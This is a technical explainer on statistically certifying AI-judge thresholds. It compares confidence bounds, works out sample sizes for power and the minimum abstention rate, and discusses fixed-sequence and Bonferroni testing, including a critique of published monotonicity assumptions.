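| Bound | Minimum, α = 10% | Minimum, α = 5% | Certified, of 716 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 150 | 600 | 51 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 141 | 72 |
| Betting | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 22 | 45 | 94 |

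The bounds with lower minimums certified more configurations. Kotte's Hoeffding bound uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which raises its minimum from 116 to 150 labels and somewhat understates how well a Hoeffding bound can do. The betting test is also cautious, because it places no bet on the first item, never sets κ above 0.5, and requires the wealth to pass under 22 orderings of the data.

Most of the certified configurations came from JSON extraction, which accounted for 47 of Hoeffding's 51, 65 of Bernstein's 72 and 72 of betting's 80. The loss on this task is graded (one minus the F1 score over the fields) and averages about 3% with very little variance, which suits the bounds that measure variance. At a 5% target, simple Hoeffding needs 600 accepted items even if every one has zero loss. Only 360 of the dataset's 600 items were for calibration, so Hoeffding could not certify any of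 the 22 JSON configurations, while Bernstein certified 9 and betting 12.

When Kotte cut the calibration share to 10% of each dataset, the betting test certified 4.2% of configurations, Bernstein 1.9% and Hoeffding 1.1%. The minimum number of labels each test needs probably explains much of this difference too. The JSON task then had only 60 calibration items, enough for the betting test to certify a 10% target but too few for Bernstein or Hoeffding.

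The experiment provides little evidence about yes-or-no losses, which are the usual case for an AI judge. On the factual and multiple-choice questions, Hoeffding certified 2 of 304 configurations, Bernstein 3 and betting 4. The models' error rates on those tasks were mostly far above the targets, which no choice of bound can fix. Kotte did not report results for the exact binomial bound.

Hoeffding–Bentkus appears only in a side analysis. Kotte proves that it certifies every threshold that simple Hoeffding certifies, whatever the variance, because h₁ is at least 2(α − R̂)². On the strict targets, it also certified everything that Bernstein and betting did. Kotte keeps the other three bounds as the main methods because none of the configurations they certified in the main run exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, 6 of the 479 configurations that Hoeffding–Bentkus certified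 exceeded their targets (1.3%), compared with one for each of the other bounds. This is a weak reason to prefer the other bounds, because the user has already agreed to a 10% error level, and violation rates close to zero suggest that the looser bounds reduce coverage for protection the user didn't ask for.

At looser targets, the ranking of Hoeffding and Bernstein reversed. With a target risk of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. At 40%, the counts were 57, 55 and 48. The configurations that become certifiable at these targets have high error rates and therefore high variance, so measuring the variance does little to tighten Bernstein's bound, while its extra term still loosens it.

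In one of Kotte's examples, a small Qwen model answers trivia questions, with 222 accepted items and an observed error rate of 21.6%. The Hoeffding bound is 29.8%, which meets a 30% target, and the Bernstein bound is 31.6%, which does not. The loss is binary, so the exact bound also applies. It is about 25.6% by a normal approximation, more than four points below the target.

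## How many labels give a good chance of passing?

With a 90% agreement target and a 10% error level, a threshold whose true risk is 5% needs about 130 accepted items to have an 80% chance of passing. A threshold whose true risk is 8% needs about 940. If the judge disagrees with people on more than 10% of all items, it has to abstain on some of them to meet the target, however many labels the team collects.

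### Validity and power

A certification test can pass a threshold whose risk exceeds α, or fail one whose risk is safely below α. A test is valid if it passes a bad threshold with probability at most δ. Its power is the probability that it passes a good one, and a valid test can still have low power. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, draw the same distinction for tests that certify a language model's failure rate. A wrong result there could put an unreliable model into use or keep a reliable, useful one from its users.

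The minimum sample sizes from the exact binomial bound ensure validity but don't account for power, the chance of passing. The table shows this chance at α = δ = 10%, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution.

| Accepted items | Disagreements allowed | True risk 2% | True risk 5% | True risk 8% | True risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 64% | 32% | 16% | 9.8% |
| 38 | 1 | 82% | 43% | 18% | 9.5% |
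| 78 | 4 | 98% | 65% | 24% | 9.9% |
| 128 | 8 | over 99% | 81% | 30% | 9.7% |

In the last column, the chance of passing stays just under 10% because the test is valid at every sample size. Power varies much more. With 22 accepted items, even a threshold with a fifth of the permitted risk fails the test more than a third of the time.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is bad, at least when the sample is small. Adding labels and testing again would break the guarantee, so the team has to consider the test's power before it starts labelling.

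The chance of passing depends on the choice of bound too. With 130 accepted items, the exact bound allows 8 disagreements, and a threshold with a true risk of 5% passes 80% of the time. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows only 6, which lowers the chance to 52%. Simple Hoeffding allows none, which lowers the chance of passing to about 1 in 800.

Low power shows up in practice as certification that succeeds on some samples and fails on others. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) repeated its calibration 20 times on different splits of the data. Half of the repeats certified a target risk of 1.5%, a quarter certified 1%, and none certified 0.5%. (It tested 23 candidate rules at once, so each had to pass at a much stricter error level than the overall 5%.)

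### The sample-size formula

Let r be the true risk of the threshold and n the number of accepted items. Let β be the chance of failing that the team will tolerate for a good threshold, so the power is 1 − β. Let z(p) be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.8) is 0.84.

The observed disagreement rate is roughly normal. If the true risk is exactly α, its mean is α and its standard deviation is √(α(1−α)/n). To keep the chance of passing at δ, the team can accept an observed rate of at most

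$$c = \alpha - z(1-\delta)\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}.$$

If the true risk is r, the observed rate has mean r and standard deviation √(r(1−r)/n). It falls below c with probability 1 − β or more if

$$r + z(1-\beta)\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} \leq c.$$

Substituting for c and solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{\left[z(1-\delta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + z(1-\beta)\sqrt{r(1-r)}\right]^2}{(\alpha - r)^2}.$$

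This standard formula appears, for one-sided tests, in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page on testing whether a production line makes too many defective parts. The notation there is different, with α for the error level and δ for the gap between the two rates. *artbin*, a program for planning clinical trials, solves the same kind of power equation. Feng and colleagues derive the corresponding expression for the power of a test that uses only human labels.

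For α = δ = 10% and r = 5%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.28 × 0.3 = 0.384 and 0.84 × 0.218 = 0.183. Squaring their sum gives 0.3225, and dividing that by 0.05² gives 129 labels. The table lists rounded results for other risks, all using the normal approximation.

| True risk r | Gap α − r | Accepted items for 80% power | Accepted items for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 points | about 60 | about 75 |
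| 5% | 5 points | about 130 | about 175 |
| 6% | 4 points | about 215 | about 295 |
| 7% | 3 points | about 400 | about 560 |
| 8% | 2 points | about 940 | about 1,340 |
| 9% | 1 point | about 3,900 | about 5,600 |

The gap matters far more than anything else in the table. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the gap takes about four times as many. Going from a risk of 8% to 9% multiplies the number by slightly more than four, because the observed rate also varies a little more at a higher risk. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* shows similar growth in small medical trials that decide whether a larger one should go ahead. Distinguishing a success rate of 40% from an unacceptable 20% takes 34 participants (at 80% power and a 5% error level), but distinguishing 30% from 20% takes 119.

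As with the minimum sample sizes, lowering δ raises the requirement less than tightening the target does. At r = 5% and 80% power, cutting δ from 10% to 1% raises it from about 130 accepted items to about 310. If the true risk is always half the target, a 95% agreement target requires about 270 accepted items and a 99% target about 1,400.

The team doesn't know r, so it has to guess from a pilot sample or from earlier use of the judge, and the chance of passing is sensitive to errors in that guess. Suppose the team plans for r = 5% and collects 130 accepted items, but the true risk is 7%. The threshold is still good, but its chance of passing is only 44%. Planning for a somewhat higher risk than the pilot estimate seems sensible, especially if the pilot was small.

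### Checking the formula against the exact test

With 130 accepted items, the exact test allows up to 8 disagreements. A threshold with a true risk of 10% passes in 8.8% of samples, so the test is valid. A threshold with a true risk of 5% passes in 79.6% of samples, close to the approximation's 80%. In Python, `scipy.stats.binom.cdf(8, 130, 0.05)` computes the 79.6% figure, and changing the numbers checks another plan.

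The exact power jumps when the test allows one more disagreement, then falls until the next jump because each extra item is another opportunity for a disagreement. With 127 accepted items, the test allows 7 disagreements and the power at r = 5% is 70%. With 128 items, it allows 8 and the power is 81%. The power then falls to 74% at 139 items and jumps to 84% at 140. From 152 items on, it never drops below 80%. NIST recommends adding 1/(α − r) to the formula's answer to correct for whole-number counts, which gives about 149 here.

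At 139 items the test is stricter than it needs to be. A threshold with a true risk of 10% would pass only 5.6% of the time, so much of the 10% error level goes unused. *Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials* shows how much power this can lose in very small samples. With 10 patients, an exact test of whether a response rate exceeds 10% has an actual error rate of 1.3% instead of the permitted 5%, and it detects a true rate of 30% only 35% of the time. Adding a tiny random number to the count lets the test use the full 5% and raises the detection rate to 52%. An AI team with 139 accepted items could do something similar by discarding 11 at random before looking at any labels. This is valid and raises the power from 74% to 81%, even though it uses fewer labels.

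The normal approximation is fine for planning but not for deciding whether a threshold passes. With 60 accepted items, it would allow 3 disagreements, but a threshold with a true risk of 10% has a 13.7% chance of producing 3 or fewer. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

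Their main proposal is a way to get more power from a fixed number of human labels. An AI evaluator labels a large extra sample, and the human labels serve to estimate how often it flags real failures and how often it raises false alarms. To use this on a judge's threshold, a team would need a second model that predicts where people disagree with the judge. Their condition for beating a test on human labels alone is demanding when disagreements are rare. At α = 10% and r = 5%, a second model that catches 90% of the disagreements could falsely flag only about 2% of the agreements. Few models are likely to predict human preferences that well. (In their experiments, an existing method called prediction-powered inference typically had more power than their own.)

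### The abstention that no number of labels can avoid

So far, the threshold's risk has been below α. How many items such a threshold can accept depends on the judge. Let μ be the judge's overall risk, the share of all items on which its verdict would differ from the human label if it never abstained. If μ is greater than α, every rule that keeps the risk among accepted items at or below α must abstain on at least

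$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all items.

The proof takes a few lines. Let C be the coverage. Accepted items contribute at most αC to the overall risk, because the rule keeps their risk at or below α. The remaining items contribute at most 1 − C, which happens if the judge would have been wrong on every one of them. So

$$\mu \leq \alpha C + (1 - C).$$

Rearranging gives C ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the minimum abstention. Kotte proves this bound the same way. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* states it as a cap on coverage and credits C. K. Chow, who in 1970 published on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

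When GPT-4 judged every item in ChatArena, Jung and colleagues measured 77.8% agreement with the human labels, so μ is 22.2%. For a 90% target, the minimum abstention rate is (0.222 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 items, GPT-4 would disagree with people on 222. Even if the team could remove only disagreements, it would have to remove 136 of them, leaving 864 verdicts with 86 disagreements, just under 10%.

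The formula does not include n, δ, the confidence score or the choice of bound. Kotte looked at 159 combinations of model, dataset and target in which μ exceeded α. Every certified threshold produced at least as much abstention as the formula requires, and so did an ideal rule that used knowledge of which answers were wrong.

A more accurate judge has a lower minimum abstention rate. In Kotte's experiments with Qwen models on trivia questions, the error rate fell from 55% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 27% for one with 72 billion. At a 10% target, the minimum abstention rate fell from 50% to 19%. But a low minimum doesn't guarantee certification, since none of the models was certified at that target.

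A team can estimate μ before it calibrates any threshold, using every randomly sampled label, including those on items where the judge would abstain. To allow for sampling error with 1,000 labels and a 10% error level, the team should subtract 4.3 percentage points from the estimated minimum, by Kotte's formula. An estimate of 13.6% then supports a claim that the minimum is at least 9.3%.

For graded losses, the minimum abstention rate can be higher. If no item's loss exceeds M, each abstention removes at most M from the total loss, and Kotte shows that the denominator becomes M − α. With μ = 22.2%, α = 10% and a maximum loss of 0.5, the judge must abstain on at least 30.5% of items.

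### Why actual abstention is much higher

One reason a team can't expect to abstain on as few as 14% of items is that the accepted items would then have a risk of exactly 10%, leaving no margin. Replacing α with the true risk r in the formula shows that a true risk of 5% requires abstaining on 18% of items, even with perfect removal of disagreements.

The larger reason is that a confidence score ranks items imperfectly, so the judge also abstains on many verdicts that people would have agreed with. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen verdict people agree with has a higher score than a randomly chosen verdict they disagree with. AUROC is 1 for a score that ranks perfectly and 0.5 for one that ranks at random. For GPT-4, Jung and colleagues measured 0.64 and 0.73 on two datasets, using the model's probability for its preferred answer as the score. Averaging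 over several simulated annotators raised these values to 0.72 and 0.76.

The next table shows roughly what such values mean for a judge with 77.8% overall agreement. It assumes that the scores for agreements and disagreements follow two bell curves of equal width, which real scores will match only loosely.

| AUROC | Abstention for a true risk of 10% | Abstention for a true risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
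| 0.64 | about 89% | over 99% |
| 0.72 | about 60% | about 91% |
| 0.76 | about 47% | about 80% |
| 0.90 | about 20% | about 37% |
| 1.00 | 14% | 18% |

At an AUROC of 0.72 and a true risk of 10%, the judge abstains on about 598 of every 1,000 items, including about 416 on which it would have agreed with people. With a useless confidence score, every threshold has the same risk of 22.2%, so the judge can only meet the target by abstaining on everything.

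The two columns also show that widening the gap between r and α reduces coverage. A threshold with a risk of 5% instead of 10% can be certified with about 130 accepted items, but at an AUROC of 0.72 it covers 9% of items instead of 40%. A threshold between the two covers more items than the 5% one but needs more accepted items to certify. Jung and colleagues reached coverage of a similar order, 31.8%, on ChatArena at the same target.

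## How does testing thresholds in a fixed order save labels?

Suppose a team wants to choose among 20 candidate thresholds, with a 90% agreement target and a 10% error level. Fixed-sequence testing can certify one of them with as few as 22 accepted items, the same minimum as for a single threshold. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level among the 20 thresholds, raises the minimum to 51. With fixed-sequence testing, the team can use the full error level for each test because it sets the order in advance and stops at the first failure.

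### Why choosing a threshold uses up the error level

A team wants the lowest threshold that passes, because that gives the most coverage, but it rarely knows beforehand which one that is. If it tests several thresholds and keeps any that pass, each bad one adds to the chance of keeping a bad threshold by luck.

Suppose five thresholds accept 22, 38, 52, 65 and 78 items, and each has a true risk just above 10%. With α = δ = 10%, the exact test allows them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 disagreements. Each threshold passes slightly less than 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them passes is about 21%. (It would be about 40% if each threshold had its own separate labels. Items accepted at a strict threshold are also accepted at the lower ones, so the results tend to go together.)

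For a threshold picked in advance, the upper confidence bound lies above the true risk at least 90% of the time. A threshold picked because its bound came out low is more likely than the others to have a bound below its true risk. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem.

### The procedure

Jung and colleagues choose a judge's threshold by fixed-sequence testing, which they credit to Peter Bauer's 1991 article on multiple testing in clinical trials. It works like this:

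1. Before looking at any labels, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Test the strictest threshold at the full error level δ.
3. If it passes, test the next one, again at the full δ, using all the items that this threshold accepts.
4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. If the very first threshold fails, certify nothing.

Here is an invented example with 500 labelled items and α = δ = 10%.

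| Threshold | Accepted items | Disagreements | Most allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 1 | passes |
| 0.90 | 80 | 2 | 4 | passes |
| 0.85 | 130 | 6 | 8 | passes |
| 0.80 | 200 | 15 | 14 | fails |
| 0.75 | 300 | 22 | 22 | not tested |

The team certifies 0.85, which covers 26% of items. A threshold of 0.75 covers 60% and would have passed if tested, but the team can't use it because testing must stop at the first failure. If testing continued, each further test would be another chance to certify a bad threshold by luck.

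Each test reuses the labels from earlier tests. The 40 items accepted at 0.95 count again at every lower threshold, so the whole sequence needs no more labels than its last test.

### Why the guarantee holds

Go down the list and find the first threshold whose true risk exceeds α. Nobody knows which one this is, but the labels have no influence on it, because the team fixed the list beforehand and the true risks are properties of the whole population. Call it λ_bad. Every threshold before it is good, so certifying one of those is not an error. Every other bad threshold comes after it, and the team can only get there by passing λ_bad. Therefore

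$$P(\text{certify a bad threshold}) \leq P(\lambda_{\text{bad}} \text{ passes}) \leq \delta.$$

The last step uses the ordinary guarantee for a single test. If no threshold on the list is bad, the procedure cannot certify a bad one.

Of the five bad thresholds above, λ_bad is the one that accepts 22 items. It passes 9.8% of the time, so the chance of certifying any of the five falls from about 21% to 9.8%.

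The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because they share labels. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) uses the same argument to certify when a power-grid operator can skip detailed checks of possible equipment failures. In that setting, the argument needs no assumption about the quality of the model that picks which checks to skip, because all of the randomness comes from which cases the operator audits.

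With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds that passed are good at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the user may therefore choose among them afterwards, even using the same data. In the example, a team that wanted more safety could use 0.90 instead of 0.85 without another test.

Testing in a fixed order saves more labels when a team has many things to certify. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) studies models that choose which kinds of data to collect before they answer. With 20 policies and 8 patterns of collected data, correcting for all 160 combinations requires 71 error-free cases per pattern at α = δ = 10%. Testing the policies in order within each pattern requires 42, because only the 8 patterns share the error level. A team that wanted a separate threshold for each of eight kinds of question could do the same.

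### The dispute over monotonic risk

The proof also holds if the risk sometimes falls as the threshold gets lower, although several papers on AI judges suggest that the proof requires the risk to be monotonic, never falling as the threshold gets lower.

Jung and colleagues define their threshold as

$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\{\lambda : \hat{R}^{+}(\lambda') \leq \alpha \text{ for all } \lambda' \geq \lambda\},$$

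the lowest threshold for which the upper confidence bound is at most α there and at every stricter threshold. Their Theorem 1 states that this threshold meets the guarantee at the chosen α and δ. They justify the order of the tests by observing that risk is "near-monotonic": it tends to increase as the threshold falls.

Their proof has a gap. It shows that for any one threshold fixed in advance, the upper bound lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, and then it substitutes the selected threshold λ̂. The result doesn't cover λ̂, because λ̂ depends on the labels. If a team tested the five bad thresholds above and kept any that passed, the same substitution would give an error level of 10%, when the real figure is about 21%.

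The theorem itself holds for a single judge and a grid fixed in advance. Because the rule stops at the first failure, the argument about λ_bad completes the proof without requiring risk to be monotonic.

In the cascade of three judges, the first judge's threshold determines which items go to the second judge. Some of the labels used to set that threshold are then reused to calibrate the second judge. Dividing δ by three accounts for running three tests, but it doesn't by itself account for this dependence. Using fresh labels for each judge would avoid this problem. The cascade's measured success rates of 90% to 91% suggest that the effect is small, at least on those datasets.

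Jin and colleagues go further and treat monotonicity as an assumption on which the guarantee relies. They reproduce the proof by Jung and colleagues, including the substitution, and describe the possible failure of monotonicity as a key limitation of the method. Li and colleagues also write that the guarantee relies on monotonicity. Yet their own theorem for choosing a threshold within a shortlist assumes only random sampling and a single human favourite for each item. (They do need a monotonicity condition for a different step, which combines that result with the chance that the favourite is on the shortlist.)

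Kotte correctly uses the first-bad-threshold argument in the lemma and notes that monotonicity affects only how to interpret the result and how much power the procedure has.

### How often agreement fails to rise with confidence

Even so, the evidence that risk isn't monotonic is worth taking seriously, because it affects coverage.

The dips that Jin and colleagues found in GPT-4's agreement with humans occurred both with the model's raw probability and with Simulated Annotators, Jung and colleagues' method of averaging over several prompts. The dips were between neighbouring bins of confidence, so R(λ) may still be monotonic, because it pools everything above the threshold. But another plot from Jin and colleagues shows agreement above each threshold for Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, and the curve for Simulated Annotators is not monotonic there either.

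Li and colleagues tested how consistently agreement rises with the threshold, using four datasets and three judges that had to pick the best of several answers. They computed agreement above each of 20 thresholds, then the fraction of threshold pairs in the wrong order, where the higher threshold had lower agreement. A score of 0 means every pair is in the right order, and random ordering would give 0.5. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, the score rose from 0.14 with five candidate answers to 0.34 with 20. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, it rose from 0.24 to 0.46, which is close to random. After the method had narrowed the candidates to a shortlist, the score for picking the winner was 0.07 or lower in every setting.

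### A learned confidence score

As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose training a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities for one of the two answers under many prompts, each containing a different subset of example human choices. With five simulated annotators and five examples each, their definition gives 155 subsets, so scoring one item can take 155 runs of the judge, compared with five for Simulated Annotators.

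The network learns from pairs of items, one where the judge agreed with the human label and one where it disagreed. Training penalises the network unless it scores the first item higher by at least a margin γ. A wider margin separates the two groups more firmly but is harder to achieve, so training adjusts γ as it goes. The paper also proves a bound on how often the network will put a new pair in the wrong order. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so its value can't be calculated, and it limits ranking mistakes, not the disagreement risk.

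The learned score ranks items better than Simulated Annotators does. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with competing answers, it put 34% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 42% for Simulated Annotators. But training it used about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, about six times the 500 in the calibration set, and each needs a human label to show whether the judge agreed.

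They then ran the three-judge cascade (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B) with those 500 labels, an 85% agreement target and δ = 10%, over 1,000 random splits. "Success" in the table is the share of splits in which measured agreement reached the target.

| Dataset | Simulated Annotators: coverage | Success | Learned score: coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
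| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned score improved both coverage and success on every one of these datasets. In a second cascade that started from Mistral-7B, success rates with the learned score ranged from 42.8% to 82.1%, again higher than with Simulated Annotators.

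The low success rates need a different explanation from the one Jin and colleagues give, that poor confidence scores break monotonicity. A correct fixed-sequence test certifies a bad threshold in at most 10% of splits, whatever the score. Noise from measuring agreement on a finite test set will make a few good thresholds look bad, but it can't explain the worst results. On HH-RLHF, with raw probability as the score, the first cascade had 58.6% coverage and a 0% success rate. If that coverage is an average over all 1,000 splits, at least 58.6% of the splits must have certified a threshold, and none of those splits reached the target.

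Even an uncorrected search over thresholds would be unlikely to fail that often. It seems more likely that the calibration and test items differed, which i.i.d. sampling is supposed to prevent, or that the code didn't match the described procedure. The experiment is good evidence that the learned score ranks items better, but weak evidence that the guarantee depends on monotonic risk.

### What non-monotonic risk costs

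If risk isn't monotonic, a bad threshold early in the order can stop the testing before it reaches good ones. Suppose the judge is most confident on a type of question that it often gets wrong. At a threshold of 0.95 it accepts 60 calibration items with a true risk of 12%, and at 0.90 it accepts 200 with a true risk of 5%. With α = δ = 10%, the 0.90 threshold would pass about 92% of the time if the team tested it alone. But the team tests it only if 0.95 passes first, which happens only 2% of the time. In the other 98% of samples, testing stops at 0.95 and the judge abstains on everything.

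The guarantee holds throughout, since abstaining on everything is never an error. The cost is entirely in coverage.

The procedure can also stop early by bad luck when the risk is perfectly monotonic. A very fine grid makes this more likely because each extra threshold is another chance to stop, even though it doesn't use up any of the error level. The exact test allows no disagreements until 38 items are accepted. If the grid starts at 22 accepted items and each step adds one, a single disagreement among the first 37 ends the procedure. At a true risk of 2%, the chance of avoiding this is 47%. With a coarser grid that goes straight from 22 accepted items to 38, the chance of passing both tests is 62%.

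The order doesn't have to follow the confidence score, as long as it is chosen without using the calibration labels. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* tests orders learned from separate problems, an order learned on a different benchmark, and orders computed only from the definitions of the rules and published constants. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest splitting the labels, using one part to find a promising order and the other to run the tests. That could help when the confidence score gives a poor order, but the labels used to find the new order can't also be used for certification.

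### The starting-point trap

Starting with the strictest threshold is risky because very few items may reach it. At α = δ = 10%, a threshold with fewer than 22 items cannot pass. If the first threshold fails, the procedure stops and certifies nothing, even if a lower threshold would have passed.

Jung and colleagues' formula has this problem if read literally. It requires every stricter threshold to pass, including those that no item reaches, where the upper bound is 100%. In practice, they suggest starting at a high value such as 0.999. With 500 labels, a single judge would pass that first test only if at least 4.4% of items scored 0.999 or more. The first judge in their cascade is tested at δ = 3.3%, so it would need at least 6.6%.

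Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, ran into this problem with a model that silences heart-monitor alarms it classifies as false. They wanted at most 5% of the silenced alarms to be real, with 95% confidence. They had more than 1,500 labelled alarms for calibration, but when they started from the strictest threshold, the procedure stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs because that threshold silenced no alarms.

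Syed and Yasaei concluded that fixed-sequence testing had no power for their task and used a Bonferroni correction over their whole grid instead. This conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the result shows that they started at the wrong threshold. At their settings, a threshold needs at least 59 silenced alarms to pass, so no order that begins with an empty set of silenced alarms could have worked. They did not report a run that began at a threshold with enough silenced alarms.

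### Where to start instead

One remedy is to leave out thresholds that accept too few items. In their image-recognition example, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images, and Kotte required at least 20 accepted items.

The minimum number of accepted items required to start the scan should suit the bound. Kotte's simple Hoeffding test needs at least 150 accepted items at α = 10%, but the scan began at the first threshold that accepted 20 or more. If that threshold accepted fewer than 150, the Hoeffding test failed and the scan ended, even if a lower threshold accepted enough. This probably reduced the number of configurations that the looser bounds certified in Kotte's comparison, and so exaggerated the differences between the bounds.

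Even with the exact bound, 22 items are too few to start with, because a good threshold often fails on a sample that small. About 80 is much safer if the true risk is well below the target. Starting at too low a threshold is also a problem, because the risk there may be close to the target.

A minimum-count rule uses the confidence scores in the calibration set but not the labels. This is nearly harmless, but the thresholds the team skips now vary from sample to sample, so the first bad threshold it tests can vary too.

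Kotte deals with this by treating the scores as fixed, which also fixes the list of thresholds. But each item's chance of a disagreement then depends on its own score, so the average risk of the accepted items in one sample may be slightly higher or lower than R(λ), the risk that the team wants to certify.

Monotonicity matters slightly for validity here, but only because the starting threshold depends on the calibration data. Suppose the judge's most confident verdicts are its riskiest. If the sample happens to contain few of them, the procedure skips the strictest thresholds, and the next threshold looks safer than it is. The chance of a false certification could then be somewhat above δ. If higher confidence always goes with lower risk, a shortage of very confident items makes the sample look riskier instead, and the guarantee holds in full.

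Using the labels to set the grid is a more serious mistake. For example, a team might start just above the highest-scoring disagreement, so that the labeled sample contains no disagreements above the first threshold. The first test would then depend on the labels, and the proof would no longer apply. Kotte reports that an earlier version of the code set the ends of the grid from the data and searched it without stopping at the first failure. Kotte switched to the fixed grid and the stopping rule before producing the published results.

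The cleanest solution is to set the grid using unlabelled items outside the calibration set, which takes extra runs of the judge but no human labels. Suppose a team plans to label 500 items and wants its first threshold to accept about 80 of them, or 16%. It can run the judge on 2,000 other items from the same source, find the score that 16% of them reach, and start there. If that threshold really accepts 16% of items, the chance that it accepts fewer than 60 of the 500 calibration items is below 1%, by a normal approximation. The team can place the remaining thresholds in the same way, for example at the scores that 25%, 40% and 60% of the unlabelled items reach.

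**Starting in several places.** If the team has little idea where the risk is low, it can start at several points on the list and work down from each. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this is valid if the error level is divided among the starting points. With five starting points and δ = 10%, each sequence is tested at 2%, and the minimum number of accepted items rises from 22 to 38. A bad threshold at the top of the list then ends only the sequence that started there, and the team can still test thresholds further down.

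## How much coverage does searching over many thresholds cost?

How much coverage is lost depends mostly on how far the judge's risk is below the target. In one experiment, correcting for a search over as many as a million pairs of thresholds cut coverage from 82% to 5% on one set of questions and left it at 100% on another. The correction has a milder effect on the minimum number of labels. For a 90% agreement target and a 10% error level, searching over a million thresholds raises the minimum from 22 accepted items to 153.

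### The Bonferroni correction

To test m thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, the team divides the error level by m and tests each threshold at δ/m. The chance that at least one bad threshold passes can't be larger than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$P(\text{some bad threshold passes}) \leq m \cdot \frac{\delta}{m} = \delta.$$

The team must fix the list of thresholds before looking at any labels, but it can test them in any order and continue after a failure. It can then use any threshold that passed, and would normally choose the one with the most coverage.

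Correcting for every threshold is useful when the team has no good order for fixed-sequence testing. Syed and Yasaei, for example, corrected for all 59 thresholds on their grid of alarm settings. At α = δ = 5%, this raises the minimum number of silenced alarms needed from 59 to 138, and their calibration set was large enough to meet it.

If the judge agrees with every human label, the minimum number of accepted items becomes

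$$n \geq \frac{\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The table shows three effects of the correction at α = δ = 10%. The last column gives the number of accepted items needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true risk is 5%. It uses a normal approximation, which somewhat overstates the requirement at the smallest error levels.

| Thresholds tested | Error level for each | Minimum accepted items | Disagreements allowed in 200 items | Items for 80% power |
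|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22 | 14 | about 130 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 51 | 9 | about 370 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 66 | 7 | about 490 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 88 | 5 | about 680 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 153 | 1 | about 1,200 |

The minimum number of labels grows with the logarithm of m, the number of thresholds searched, because each extra agreement makes a lucky run less likely by a constant factor. A threshold with a true risk of 10% produces n agreements in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. Another 22 items cut that probability to about a tenth, which allows a search over ten times as many thresholds with about the same overall chance of error.

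When the number of labels is fixed, searching over more thresholds reduces coverage. With 200 accepted items, a threshold tested alone can pass at an observed disagreement rate of 7%, but one of 20 candidates can pass only at 4.5% or less. If the rate is 6%, the team has to move to a stricter threshold, which leaves fewer items for the test and so requires a wider margin.

### Why the correction is loose

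The correction allows for the worst case, in which no two bad thresholds ever pass on the same sample. In practice, neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items, so they tend to pass or fail together.

Suppose one threshold accepts 200 calibration items and a slightly lower one accepts the same 200 plus two more. At α = δ = 10%, the exact test allows 14 disagreements at either threshold. If the lower threshold passes, there are at most 14 disagreements among its 202 items, so there are at most 14 among the 200, and the higher threshold passes too. If both thresholds have a true risk of 10%, the chance that at least one passes is 9.3%, the same as for the higher threshold alone, so testing the lower one adds no risk of error. A Bonferroni correction would still halve δ, reducing the number of disagreements allowed from 14 to 12.

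Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the correction's actual error rate is typically much smaller than δ for this reason. A fine grid widens this gap because it adds many thresholds that barely differ. Twenty thresholds spaced five percentage points of coverage apart are usually better than one threshold for every score in the calibration set. Rounding to the coarse grid loses at most about five points of coverage.

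Holm's correction recovers a little of the lost coverage without weakening the guarantee. The team sorts the thresholds by p-value, tests the smallest p-value at δ/m, the next at δ/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. If 12 of 20 thresholds pass at 0.5%, the next one only has to pass at 1.25%. With 200 accepted items, it can then have 10 disagreements instead of 9. The first threshold still has to pass at the Bonferroni level, so the minimum of 51 accepted items doesn't change. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used both corrections to choose when an AI evaluator should defer, and found that they could select different rules.

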